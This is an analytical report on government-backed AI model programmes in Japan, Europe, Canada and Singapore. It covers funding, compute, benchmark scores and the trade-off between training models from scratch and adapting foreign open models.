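Sakana AI, which Ha and two colleagues founded in 2023, used to avoid training large models. When it announced its second large funding round, it described training "yet another large foundation model from scratch" as reinventing the wheel. It merged existing open models instead, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for good combinations. It also built Fugu, a system that divides a task among other companies' models and combines their work.

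Sakana AI's Japanese-language models, called Namazu, are also built on foreign models. The one it sells online uses Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Sakana AI acknowledged at its release. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) introduced the newest on 25 November. This model starts from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana continued the pre-training and did all the later training itself, partly with techniques from GENIAC-supported research. It trained the model to reason before answering and concentrated on office work, such as searching the web and answering from long documents. With 30 billion parameters, the model is small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

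Sakana compared Namazu Small on 25 benchmarks with Nvidia's own finished version of Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has about four times as many parameters. These averages come from its published scores:

| Type of task | Benchmarks | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Using documents and following instructions | 8 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
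| Knowledge | 8 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| All | 25 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Namazu Small has the best overall average, but it beats Super on only 13 of the 25 benchmarks. Almost 40 percent of its lead comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where it scored 73.5 against Super's 36.1. Its advantage is more consistent on documents, where it won seven of eight tests. On a test of long Japanese documents from LLM-jp, it scored 86 against Super's 60.

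The larger model won seven of the eight knowledge tests. Namazu Small answered 8 percent of short factual questions in Japanese correctly, slightly less than Nvidia's Nano and about a third of Super's score. Adapting the model for Japanese work did not add many facts about Japan, although the model can look up many of them. Specialising therefore let a small model beat a larger related model on the tasks it was trained for, but on few others.

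In October Sakana announced that it would train a model from scratch after all, provisionally named Sawara. At the company's Tokyo symposium, Ha divided Japan's AI sovereignty into pre-training, later training to fit Japanese values, and the ability to combine domestic models with the world's best ones (Sakana AI, 2026). Namazu and Fugu cover the second and third, and Sawara would add the first. In a CNBC interview summarised in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026), Ha said that training from scratch is becoming feasible.

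In a November interview with TechCrunch, reported in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026), Ha said that the long-term aim is industry and manufacturing, but that he sees a more immediate need in security. Government agencies often want to audit a model's training data and run the model inside their own buildings. An adapted model often meets only the second requirement, since its original training data may be secret. Ha also said that open models tend to be biased towards their creators and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. He accepts that Sawara alone will not end Japan's reliance on foreign AI.

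Training was due to start in November. Sakana hopes to release a small version in spring 2027 and a larger one later that year, but has not disclosed their size or design. The defence ministry, a likely customer, gave Sakana a research contract in July, and on 27 November the company founded a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to make defence and intelligence one of its main businesses, according to Sakana AI (2026). The case for Sawara therefore resembles South Korea's more than Noetra's, because it depends more on control over the model than on data that others lack.

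### Whether the chips come too late

Noetra's chips are supposed to start running in June 2028, two years after the government chose the company. Rubin is Nvidia's latest generation now but probably won't be by then, and South Korea's target went out of date in less than two years. The schedule is also tight, because the omni-modal model is due in the fiscal year that ends in March 2029, about ten months after the chips are due to start.

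Ten months is enough for the training itself, as SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K1 in 73 days on far fewer chips. Noetra can also develop its methods on rented computers in the meantime. And robots reach the market more slowly than chatbots, since they need long tests wherever they could injure someone. IDC considers this slow testing a further risk, because AI may change a great deal during a robot's trials. But foreign competitors have to test their robots too, so a late start should set Noetra back less than it would a chatbot developer.

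The wait would matter less still if the investors spent it collecting data and agreeing on how to share it.

### Whether rivals will share their data

IDC considers data a bigger risk than chips. Each investor's data is confidential and helps set it apart from its rivals, many of which are also investors. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries all make industrial robots, for example, and DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak all make machine tools. A record of how one company sets up its factory machines could be very useful to a competitor. Before any company shares its data, IDC wants rules on where the data is stored, who can see it and how Noetra protects it. It also warns that companies may demand priority for their own products in return, which could lead to a model that is "optimal for no one".

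The companies do have a strong reason to cooperate. Chinese manufacturers are moving into one Japanese industry after another, and Asia Times argues that their Japanese rivals must keep up in physical AI. Some of the data Akazawa listed is also less commercially sensitive, such as records of robots clearing debris at Fukushima, which don't reveal any carmaker's methods.

Noetra has assured companies that they will be able to manage their data themselves, according to 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026). The simplest way to do this would be to give each company a copy of the model to fine-tune privately. But then the factory data would never reach the shared model, which would lose the advantage that was supposed to justify it. A company could fine-tune a foreign open model privately in much the same way. Noetra therefore needs at least some investors to let their data into the common training set,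 and it has not explained publicly how it will persuade them.

### Whether general models will catch up

Even with good data, Noetra could lose to a foreign developer whose model was trained on far more data of other kinds. A robot in a care home needs to understand speech, recognise thousands of objects and cope with situations that no factory has recorded. Tests of Namazu Small suggest that specialised training can help a great deal on the chosen tasks while a larger model keeps its advantage in broad knowledge. Those were tests of text, though, and the knowledge a robot needs is harder to find online.

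In July, in the same week as Noetra's announcement, the Japanese robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on Cosmos and Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's open models for physical AI. This is sensible, since Noetra's model for the physical world is years away. Noetra will therefore have to persuade its own shareholders to switch from models they already use, made by the company that supplies Noetra's chips.

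Even if a general model gets ahead, developers could still use a well-organised record of how Japanese factories, hospitals and robots work to train Noetra's next model or adapt somebody else's. That record should keep its value for longer than foundation models, which Ha has called one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. Tamba's fear of a stopped production line is also a reason to have a domestic model, but that model would only need to be good enough to keep the factory running. Specialising is therefore a stronger reason to collect data than to spend heavily on chips, where IDC thinks most of the first year's money is going.

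## Pooling public money or backing a company: Europe and Canada

South Korea, India and Japan each pay for their own models. European governments and Canada tend to doubt that one middle power can do this well, so they have tried either sharing a model among several governments or having one government support a private developer with public money and contracts, in the hope that it grows big enough to compete. The EU's institutions mostly support shared models, while France and Canada have each backed a company.

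Either way, the usual goal is a large general model, not a specialised one like Noetra's. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, Cyron and Jitsev, two researchers at Germany's publicly funded Helmholtz centres, argue that specialised models are not enough for technological sovereignty. They do not object to using open-weight models from the United States and China but, like Kan and colleagues, warn that the supply could stop. They also know of no evidence that anyone can adapt an older generation of models to match the next one. If Europe lost access to a new generation, it would therefore fall behind in research and industry, however well it adapted the old one.

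If an old model cannot substitute for a new one, as this argument holds, a European model that trails by a generation doesn't solve the problem either. Cyron and Jitsev also claim, less convincingly, that only people who have built frontier models can properly assess their risks. An assessor mostly needs to know the training data and methods, and a fully open frontier model from any country would come with both.

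### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's main attempt at a large shared model began as a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened it on 13 February 2026. According to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission wanted a general-purpose model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The prize was one year's use of up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and European governments buy and share supercomputers.

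*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), published by the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA, lists the conditions for the competition. A company had to lead each team, though universities could join. Entrants had to be based in the EU and under EU control. They also needed experience with models above 100 billion parameters and expertise in all 24 official EU languages. The winner must comply with the EU's AI Act and publish the model's weights and architecture.

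The Commission had divided an earlier prize, the Large AI Grand Challenge, among five winners. Each had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. They could release the model for non-commercial use only, or keep it and just publish their findings. Moving from five small winners to one large one resembles South Korea's shift from its tournament to Frontier AI.

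On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its partners include two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation. The model should have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027 (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026). Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, gave Reuters a slightly tighter deadline of within a year of June 2026. He also said that Domyn would train the model from scratch and make it fully open and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own computers for free (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). If he keeps that promise, EUROPA will publish more than the weights and architecture the contest requires, which are not enough to reproduce a model.

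The size requirement is less ambitious than it looks. The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with "the world's most advanced AI systems", but A.X K1 had passed that size before the contest opened, and Kimi K3 is seven times that size. EUROPA would be about as large as A.X K1 but released roughly a year and a half later. Total parameter count is also a poor test of effort, because the Commission encouraged a mixture of experts, a design that can add parameters without much extra computation. A performance target, like South Korea's 95 percent, becomes outdated quickly but at least measures what the government wants.

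The Commission has not said how many chips the prize would provide. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, and the rest of the network might have somewhat more, many of them older. On those assumptions, the prize would provide very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 chips for a year. SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K1 on a similar number in 73 days, so the allocation should be enough for one training run of that size, with time left for experiments.

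Sharka makes the same point more boldly. He says Europe already has what it needs in EuroHPC, because training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. He is right that training takes less, and a public programme can leave the serving to others. But frontier developers also use a great deal of computing for experiments and reinforcement learning, and even at a company as small as Soket, the final run was no more than 30 percent of the cost. EUROPA seems well enough equipped to produce a good large model, but I am more doubtful that it will outperform the state of the art, unless the "range of tasks" turns out to be short.

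### A shared model that depends on one company

Sharka founded Domyn in 2016 under the name iGenius. It sells AI to banks, insurers, defence contractors and governments that would rather own a model than rent one. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn's earlier models, including Colosseum-355B and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large, so the company has already worked near the required scale. In October 2026 it released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy.

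In August Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 percent of it as debt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). The money is for Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is probably several times as many chips as the EU's prize provides, and of a newer type than most of EuroHPC's. The company leading Europe's public model may therefore have more computing power of its own than the EU's prize gives it. The award could still help Domyn in other ways, such as getting the training data that Sharka wants from institutions. In June he expected the first agreements with governments within weeks.

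The debt makes the project more fragile. According to trade reports, Domyn's recurring revenue is in the tens of millions a year, and it hopes to reach €1 billion within three years. It has to repay its lenders about $1 billion whether or not it meets that target, while its chips lose value. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is also one of Domyn's backers, and Domyn says it is building its supercomputer in partnership with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. This foreign involvement doesn't break the contest's rule on EU control, but it complicates the claim that EUROPA makes Europe independent.

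If Domyn ran out of money after the release, anyone could still use the published weights, which is an advantage of paying for an open model. The expertise would be harder to keep. Domyn (2026) says that building expertise and infrastructure matters even more than the model, and South Korea's ministry says much the same. Fraunhofer's researchers would preserve some of that expertise, but most of the engineers who have worked on the largest training runs would probably be looking for jobs and might join American companies, which pay well.

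### What Europe's other consortia have delivered

Several European groups were training shared models before EUROPA. Of these, EuroLLM, whose members include universities in Lisbon and Edinburgh, has made the most complete release. Its largest model has 22 billion parameters and covers all 24 official EU languages (CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*). *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report, describes results competitive with similarly sized models. The team published the base model, a version that follows instructions, its multilingual web data and its code.

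EuroLLM's developers aimed for a model that universities and small organisations could still run and study, not a frontier model, and they succeeded. Alexandra Birch, a professor at Edinburgh, says this is why they chose 22 billion parameters as a balance (University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*).

OpenEuroLLM is a larger collaboration that started in February 2025. It has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, an average of less than €2 million per partner. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March that it had secured time on four EuroHPC supercomputers but would need more. It planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the next summer, followed by a larger one. The project has since published checkpoints (snapshots from an unfinished training run) of Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for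 transparent AI in Europe* also describes a training run for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Besides those checkpoints, the partners have published a catalogue of training data and the code for pre-training, later training and evaluation. They also trained a series of models with 2 billion parameters to learn how much text in each language a multilingual model needs. A national team elsewhere could reuse much of this work, but it is not a finished assistant that a ministry could start using.

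Prelude also shows a drawback of building one model for many countries. According to OpenEuroLLM, about 80 percent of the model's 10 trillion training tokens are English, code and mathematics, and the other 20 percent cover 36 target languages. That averages about 55 billion tokens per language. Every government that joins a shared model can reasonably ask for its own language to be included, but each added language leaves less of the training for the others.

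Germany's SOOFI is a national project within a European funding scheme. The economy ministry pays for it with EU money, and the German AI Association coordinates the German research institutes, universities and companies involved. *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe* introduced its first model, Soofi S, in June 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the consortium trained it from scratch on 27 trillion tokens, mainly of English and German. In the consortium's own tests, it scored highest in German among open models of its size. The first release was a base model, with versions for dialogue and agents to follow.

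SOOFI's developers concentrated on two languages and on industrial uses, such as analysing long technical documents. They trained the model in Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre instead of waiting for time on public supercomputers. A wider consortium would struggle to agree on these choices.

### Whether consortia are too slow and too divided

The record supports one part of the usual complaint about consortia, that they are slow. OpenEuroLLM has been running for almost two years and its best-known model is still unfinished, while SK Telecom published A.X K1 four months after South Korea's ministry chose its team. SK Telecom had its own chips and a single management, whereas OpenEuroLLM has to apply for computing time and coordinate 20 organisations.

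Europe has also divided its effort between consortia, not just within them. By the usual rule of thumb, Soofi S took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Prelude needs about the same, which together is only about half of A.X K1's training compute. One Fraunhofer institute, IAIS, is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, SOOFI and EUROPA. Before those, it led the consortium behind Teuken-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model it introduced in *Multilingual and Open Source*. This is probably partly wasteful duplication and partly how the institute learned enough to join a project of EUROPA's size.

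Shared funding does not have to be slow. The Commission named a winner four months after opening the Grand Challenge, and Domyn has a year to deliver. The main difference is that one company is in charge. Small public teams can move quickly as well. In Switzerland, two universities and a national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a fully open model, without a large international consortium.

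The German innovation agency SPRIND has found another way to avoid dividing money by country. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge is a German programme worth €125 million, but a jury chose the teams from applicants across Europe. SPRIND (2026) announced ten finalists in July: three from Germany, two from France, one from Italy, and four from outside the EU (two each from Britain and Switzerland).

Each team can get up to €26.5 million over three stages and gives up no shares. Ten full awards would cost €265 million, more than twice the budget, so SPRIND must be planning to drop most of the teams. It hopes to end up with three frontier laboratories, and SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) rules out projects that merely improve existing designs. The sums are tiny by American standards, but Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, so €26.5 million could be enough for a good team to show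 that a new method works. The team would then need much more money, and Europe has no obvious public source of it.

### The gigafactories

The EU also wants far more computing power. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. They would add to 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to Europe's supercomputers. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU, and that together they would more than double the bloc's AI computing power.

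The plan needs about €30 billion. The EU and its member states would pay around €10 billion and private investors the rest, but only about €1 billion of this is committed so far. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That is about when Noetra's data centre should open, and at least half a year after EUROPA's planned release.

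Even the full €30 billion looks low for seven sites with 100,000 chips each, because it leaves about €43,000 per chip for the hardware, buildings and power connections combined. South Korea's budget proposal comes to nearly $290,000 for each of its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. The Korean figure probably covers more than the chips, and the EU and South Korea may count chips differently, but the gap is so large that the EU will probably have to build fewer sites, use older chips or spend more.

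A gigafactory also needs customers. EUROPA won about 2.5 percent of a much smaller network, and no European developer has yet trained a model on close to 100,000 chips. If European demand doesn't grow, the private investors will want to rent the capacity to whoever pays, including American companies. The sites would then add to Europe's economy and give it some control over where data is kept, but they would do little for European models, and the chips will come from American suppliers whoever the customers are.

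### Mistral and Cohere

Backing a company avoids many of these problems. Its managers can choose the languages, the size of the model and the release date without consulting 20 partners, and private investors share the cost. It also has customers who complain when something doesn't work. A government can help by buying the product, which at least ensures the public gets something useful for its money.

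Mistral AI is the leading European example. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder, and the armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. Most of Mistral's funding is private. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company, valuing it at €11.7 billion. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also own shares. By early 2026 Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, many times the figure given for Domyn in trade reports.

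Mistral Large 3, the largest model Mistral released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. A European company had already released an open-weight model with well over 400 billion parameters two months before the Commission offered a prize for one.

Mistral also wants its own computing power, so it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to build a data centre outside Paris. Stanciuc notes that lenders will finance a building full of GPUs on terms that no venture fund would offer for a model. Debt lets the founders keep more of the company, which eases concern about foreign ownership, but it also commits Mistral to payments that a research consortium doesn't have to make.

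Canada has put even more public money behind one developer. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells models to businesses and governments, many of which want to run them on their own computers. In December 2024 the federal government offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, which it was to buy from a data centre in Canada run by the American company CoreWeave. In October 2026 the government added a stake in Cohere of up to C$1.6 billion (a little over US$1.1 billion), about three times the estimated budget of South Korea's whole tournament.

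Cohere is also expanding in Europe, and chose Paris as its regional headquarters in 2025. Canada alone is a small market for a model developer, and the company could eventually repay the state through sales abroad, though some Canadian taxpayers may wonder why their money should support jobs in France. If European governments became large customers, they would also share the cost of Cohere's models with Canada, without a treaty or consortium.

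Both approaches have trouble attracting customers. According to 葉, Sharka names two obstacles for European AI: too little investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to use European systems. The preference for European suppliers that Macron asked for would help attract customers. It would also make it easier for Mistral or Domyn to sell a product worse than its rivals, and public agencies would bear much of the cost.

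### When the company changes

A company that has long served a country's interests can be sold to a foreign owner. In 2024 the American chip company AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company, for about $665 million. Silo had helped to train open models for Nordic languages on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. The models remained available after the sale, and Silo became one of the leaders of OpenEuroLLM under its new owner. But Europe no longer controls one of the few companies that had learned to train large models on its public supercomputers.

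Canada and France can both review foreign takeovers and block them on national security grounds, whether or not the state owns shares. A stake can also give the government a board seat or a veto over a sale, depending on its terms. Neither takeover reviews nor a stake can stop a company's best researchers from leaving, and an American laboratory that hires 50 of them gains much of what it would have gained by buying the company.

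Changes of licence are more common. Mistral became known in 2023 for models that anyone could download and use commercially. In February 2024 it withheld the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, and sold access through Microsoft, which made a small investment at the same time. Mistral returned to open weights for its flagship with Mistral Large 3. Each decision may have made business sense, but a ministry that had planned around open weights in 2023 would have waited almost two years for another flagship on the same terms.

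A contract can deal with this better than a shareholding can. A government that pays for a model can demand a permanent copy of the weights, the right to adapt it and enough documentation for another team to take over. The Grand Challenge meets some of these demands by requiring an open release. Companies will resist such terms if their income depends on keeping the weights secret, so a government would probably have to pay more to get them. The extra cost seems worth paying if the purpose of the programme is control, because without those rights the government has only replaced a foreign supplier with a domestic one.

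Foreign investors are less of a concern than dependence on Nvidia as a supplier. Minority shareholders such as Nvidia or G42 usually cannot direct a company, and few developers outside the United States and China could raise enough money without such investors. A fully state-owned developer would depend on Nvidia's supplies just as much.

### The case for a joint laboratory

A more ambitious proposal is for middle powers on several continents to set up a joint laboratory. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954, or to Airbus, which began as a project of French and German aircraft makers. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has likened the gigafactories to a CERN for AI, but they would only be data centres, whereas CERN has its own staff and a common research programme.

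The argument starts from how much these governments are already planning to spend separately:

| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €10 billion, mostly uncommitted | Data centres |
| Noetra, Japan | About $6.1 billion over five years | Models for robots and industry |
| Frontier AI, South Korea | About $3.5 billion | A large general model |
| Cohere, Canada | Up to C$1.6 billion | A stake in one developer |
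| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.1 billion over five years | Chips, data, training and many models |

Together these come to a little over $20 billion, most of it spread over several years. Microsoft spent more than three times as much on AI in 2025 alone, so a joint laboratory could not match the American companies with this money. The better comparison is with China, whose developers stay within six to nine months of the frontier with a tenth of the world's computing power. The combined sum is less than half of Alibaba's three-year plan, but most Chinese developers are much smaller than Alibaba. A well-run laboratory with this money might reach their level, which seems unlikely for Canada or Italy alone.

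Pooling would also bring together skilled people, who are scarcer than chips in most of these countries, and give the members more bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, and Japan supplies materials that chip factories need. The United States would find it riskier to cut off a group like that than any one of its members.

Language models also suit this kind of cooperation because much of pre-training, the expensive part, is the same for every member. They all need a model that can write code and reason. The members could train a base model together and give each government a full copy of the weights to adapt. No member could then take the current model away from the others, although a country that left would lose access to the next one.

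The objections to consortia apply more strongly here. Ministers will want the data centre and the jobs in their own countries. Airbus succeeded with factories spread across several countries, but it had decades of state loans, and its aircraft took years rather than months to become obsolete. Many of the members' companies also compete with each other. Getting Fanuc and Yaskawa to share data is difficult, which suggests that including Hyundai and Volkswagen would be too.

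The EUROPA arrangement could reduce the delays, because governments would agree on a budget and a deadline and one organisation would make the technical decisions. It would not settle what to do with a model that was both useful and dangerous. A model close to the frontier could help people break into computer systems. Some members would then want to keep its weights secret, while others would have joined because they were promised an open model. Before training began, members would need to agree on who decides whether to release the weights, because a government that already holds a copy cannot be made to give it back.

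## Building on foreign models

A government can adapt a model that a foreign company has published, or buy access to a proprietary one, instead of paying for a new model. It can then spend most of its money on getting ministries, hospitals and firms to use AI. Many governments do this because they can't afford anything else, but some researchers recommend it to fairly rich countries too.

### The argument against training

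The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the fullest case for building on foreign models. The institute, which the former British prime minister founded to advise governments, argues that a state-of-the-art model now takes billions of dollars in chips, data and staff. It also says that AI creates value only when people use it, so applications matter more than models. In its view, a country that refuses better foreign systems will fall behind the countries that use them, so the refusal itself threatens sovereignty.

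The institute wants governments to sign multi-year agreements with frontier developers that guarantee computing power for priority sectors, stable prices, uninterrupted service and the right to audit. Neighbouring countries could negotiate together for better terms. The institute also recommends that each government build enough domestic computing power to run models, but not to train frontier ones, and fine-tune open-weight models for its own languages, laws and public services. These smaller models would handle sensitive or routine work, and frontier systems would handle the hard problems.

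The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because most national programmes don't aim for the frontier. The computing for Motif 3 cost only about $15 million, so many governments could afford to train a modest model from scratch. Spending even that much is harder to justify if the model is weaker than a free one. The institute expects wide use of AI to bring most countries "far greater returns" than training frontier models, but it doesn't estimate either return. It also cites Japan's Fugaku-LLM as an example of fine-tuning, which is odd because Japanese researchers trained that model from scratch.

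Brookings agrees with only part of this. It argues that trying to control everything from minerals and energy to chips, data and models is infeasible for almost any country and likely to leave governments with investments nobody uses. Under its alternative, "managed interdependence", a country lists its dependencies, reduces the ones it can, finds several suppliers for the rest and insists on technical standards that make switching easy. A country can do this and still train its own models, as South Korea arguably does with chips bought from Nvidia.

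Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though still a form of dependence. It doubts that middle powers can develop national models without outside help, but it thinks such models could build public trust.

The three institutions therefore agree that self-sufficiency is unrealistic, and few governments dispute this. Only the Tony Blair Institute clearly advises most governments against training models from scratch.

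Some of this advice comes from people close to the companies that would benefit. Four of the seven outside experts whom the Tony Blair Institute thanks work for Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings. These ties are a good reason to compare the recommended contract terms with what the companies offer, though they don't make the advice wrong.

### How a team adapts a model

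Singapore has one of the best-documented programmes. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of models for languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023 but has since built on foreign models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Singapore made version 3.

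A team choosing a base model tests the available models in its own languages and checks that the licences allow what it plans to do. On a set of Southeast Asian tests, Google's Gemma 2 averaged 55.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 44.6 and Meta's Llama 3.1 41.5, all in versions with fewer than 10 billion parameters. AI Singapore chose Gemma because it scored highest, and Llama to show that the method also works on a weaker base.

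**Extending the vocabulary.** A tokenizer built mostly for English may have few tokens for Khmer or Tamil script, so it cuts a single word into many pieces. The model then needs more computing to read or write the same sentence, and less text fits into its context window, the amount it can take in at once. A team can add common syllables or words as new tokens. However, a model uses one list of numbers to represent each token it reads and another to compute how likely that token is to come next, and a new token has neither. Developers often start with the average of the numbers for the pieces that used to spell the word, then let training adjust them. Many teams don't extend the vocabulary because doing so disturbs parameters that already work.

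The main danger of continued pre-training is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on Thai, for example, overwrites some of what the model had learned about English or mathematics. Developers usually counter this by mixing in text similar to the original training data. Ng and colleagues tested different mixtures in small runs of 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55 percent regional languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent code. They then trained Llama and Gemma on 200 billion tokens each, using 64 chips across eight rented Amazon machines. Llama took about six days and Gemma about ten. Average scores on the regional tests rose by 6 to 7 points.

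**Fine-tuning.** Continued pre-training had damaged Llama's ability to follow instructions, so the team had to restore it. They first trained the model on about 9.5 million pairs of instructions and answers, mostly in English and about reasoning, mathematics and code, and then on 7.3 million more, 5 million of them in regional languages. The team generated those 5 million with larger Gemma and Qwen models, so much of the regional-language data also came from foreign AI. Finally, they combined the model's parameters with those of other versions of the same base to recover lost skills.

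A team has to test both the new languages and the model's old skills, since a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. The finished Llama version scored 61.8 on the regional tests, up from 41.5, and the Gemma version scored 69.4, up from 55.3. Both also improved slightly in English, so forgetting was not a serious problem in this case.

### What the newest SEA-LION cost and gained

AI Singapore released SEA-LION v4.8 in September 2026. It comes in two sizes and builds on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, as does Sakana's Namazu Small. The technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate how much computing the model required.

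The team trained the smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens, which took about 114 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, was trained on only 33.5 billion tokens, which took 187 hours on the same number of chips. Fine-tuning began with 12 hours on 72 chips for the smaller model and 24 hours on 112 chips for the larger one. Together, these runs used roughly 13,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of what SK Telecom needed to pre-train A.X K1.

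The report gives no price. India's government valued Soket's chips at the equivalent of about $1.30 per chip-hour, and the South Korean teams' chips cost the equivalent of about $7 per chip-hour to rent. At those rates, the computing for both SEA-LION models would cost between $17,000 and $90,000. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add far more, but a small country could still afford to repeat the work every year.

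Much of the fine-tuning was distillation. The new model produced answers, a much larger Nemotron model showed which tokens it would have preferred at each point, and training moved the smaller model towards those choices. These are the scores before and after adaptation on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | SEA-LION (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION (120B) |
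|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for just over 60 percent of the larger model's gain. Nvidia's original model was almost useless in Burmese but already fairly good in Indonesian, where it gained only 2 points. Adaptation seems to help most with a language that the original developer neglected, as long as the team can find or generate enough text in it.

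The smaller model's general knowledge scores fell by roughly 4 to 8 points in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, but rose in Filipino and Indonesian. The larger model had no such losses.

The tokenizer is a more lasting problem. Nvidia's produces about five times as many tokens for the same text in Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. AI Singapore kept it anyway, to avoid changing the parameters tied to each token. *SEA-LION-v4.8* acknowledges that more training data cannot fully make up for the extra tokens.

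### Which models governments build on

CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects, and 25 of them disclose which existing model they use. Llama appears in 14 of the 25, followed by models from Mistral, Google (mostly Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). Some projects use more than one.

Llama's lead may reflect old decisions. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez also counted 14 uses of Llama in data from January 2026, so few if any of the projects CNAS added in the following months use it. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland had built on Mistral's models, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports no new ones between February 2025 and the end of that year. Qwen gained one national project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates.

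Latam-GPT is one of the largest projects based on Llama. Chile leads the project, which uses text from across Latin America. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, describes it as an attempt to reduce the linguistic biases and cultural gaps of other models. According to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a further 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English.

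Latam-GPT's continued pre-training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, nearly 50 times as much as that of the smaller SEA-LION model. Latam-GPT used twice as many tokens, but its base model, Llama, uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, while SEA-LION's Nemotron base uses 3 billion. The choice of base can therefore affect compute far more than the amount of local text does. Even so, Latam-GPT needed only about 6 percent of A.X K1's training compute.

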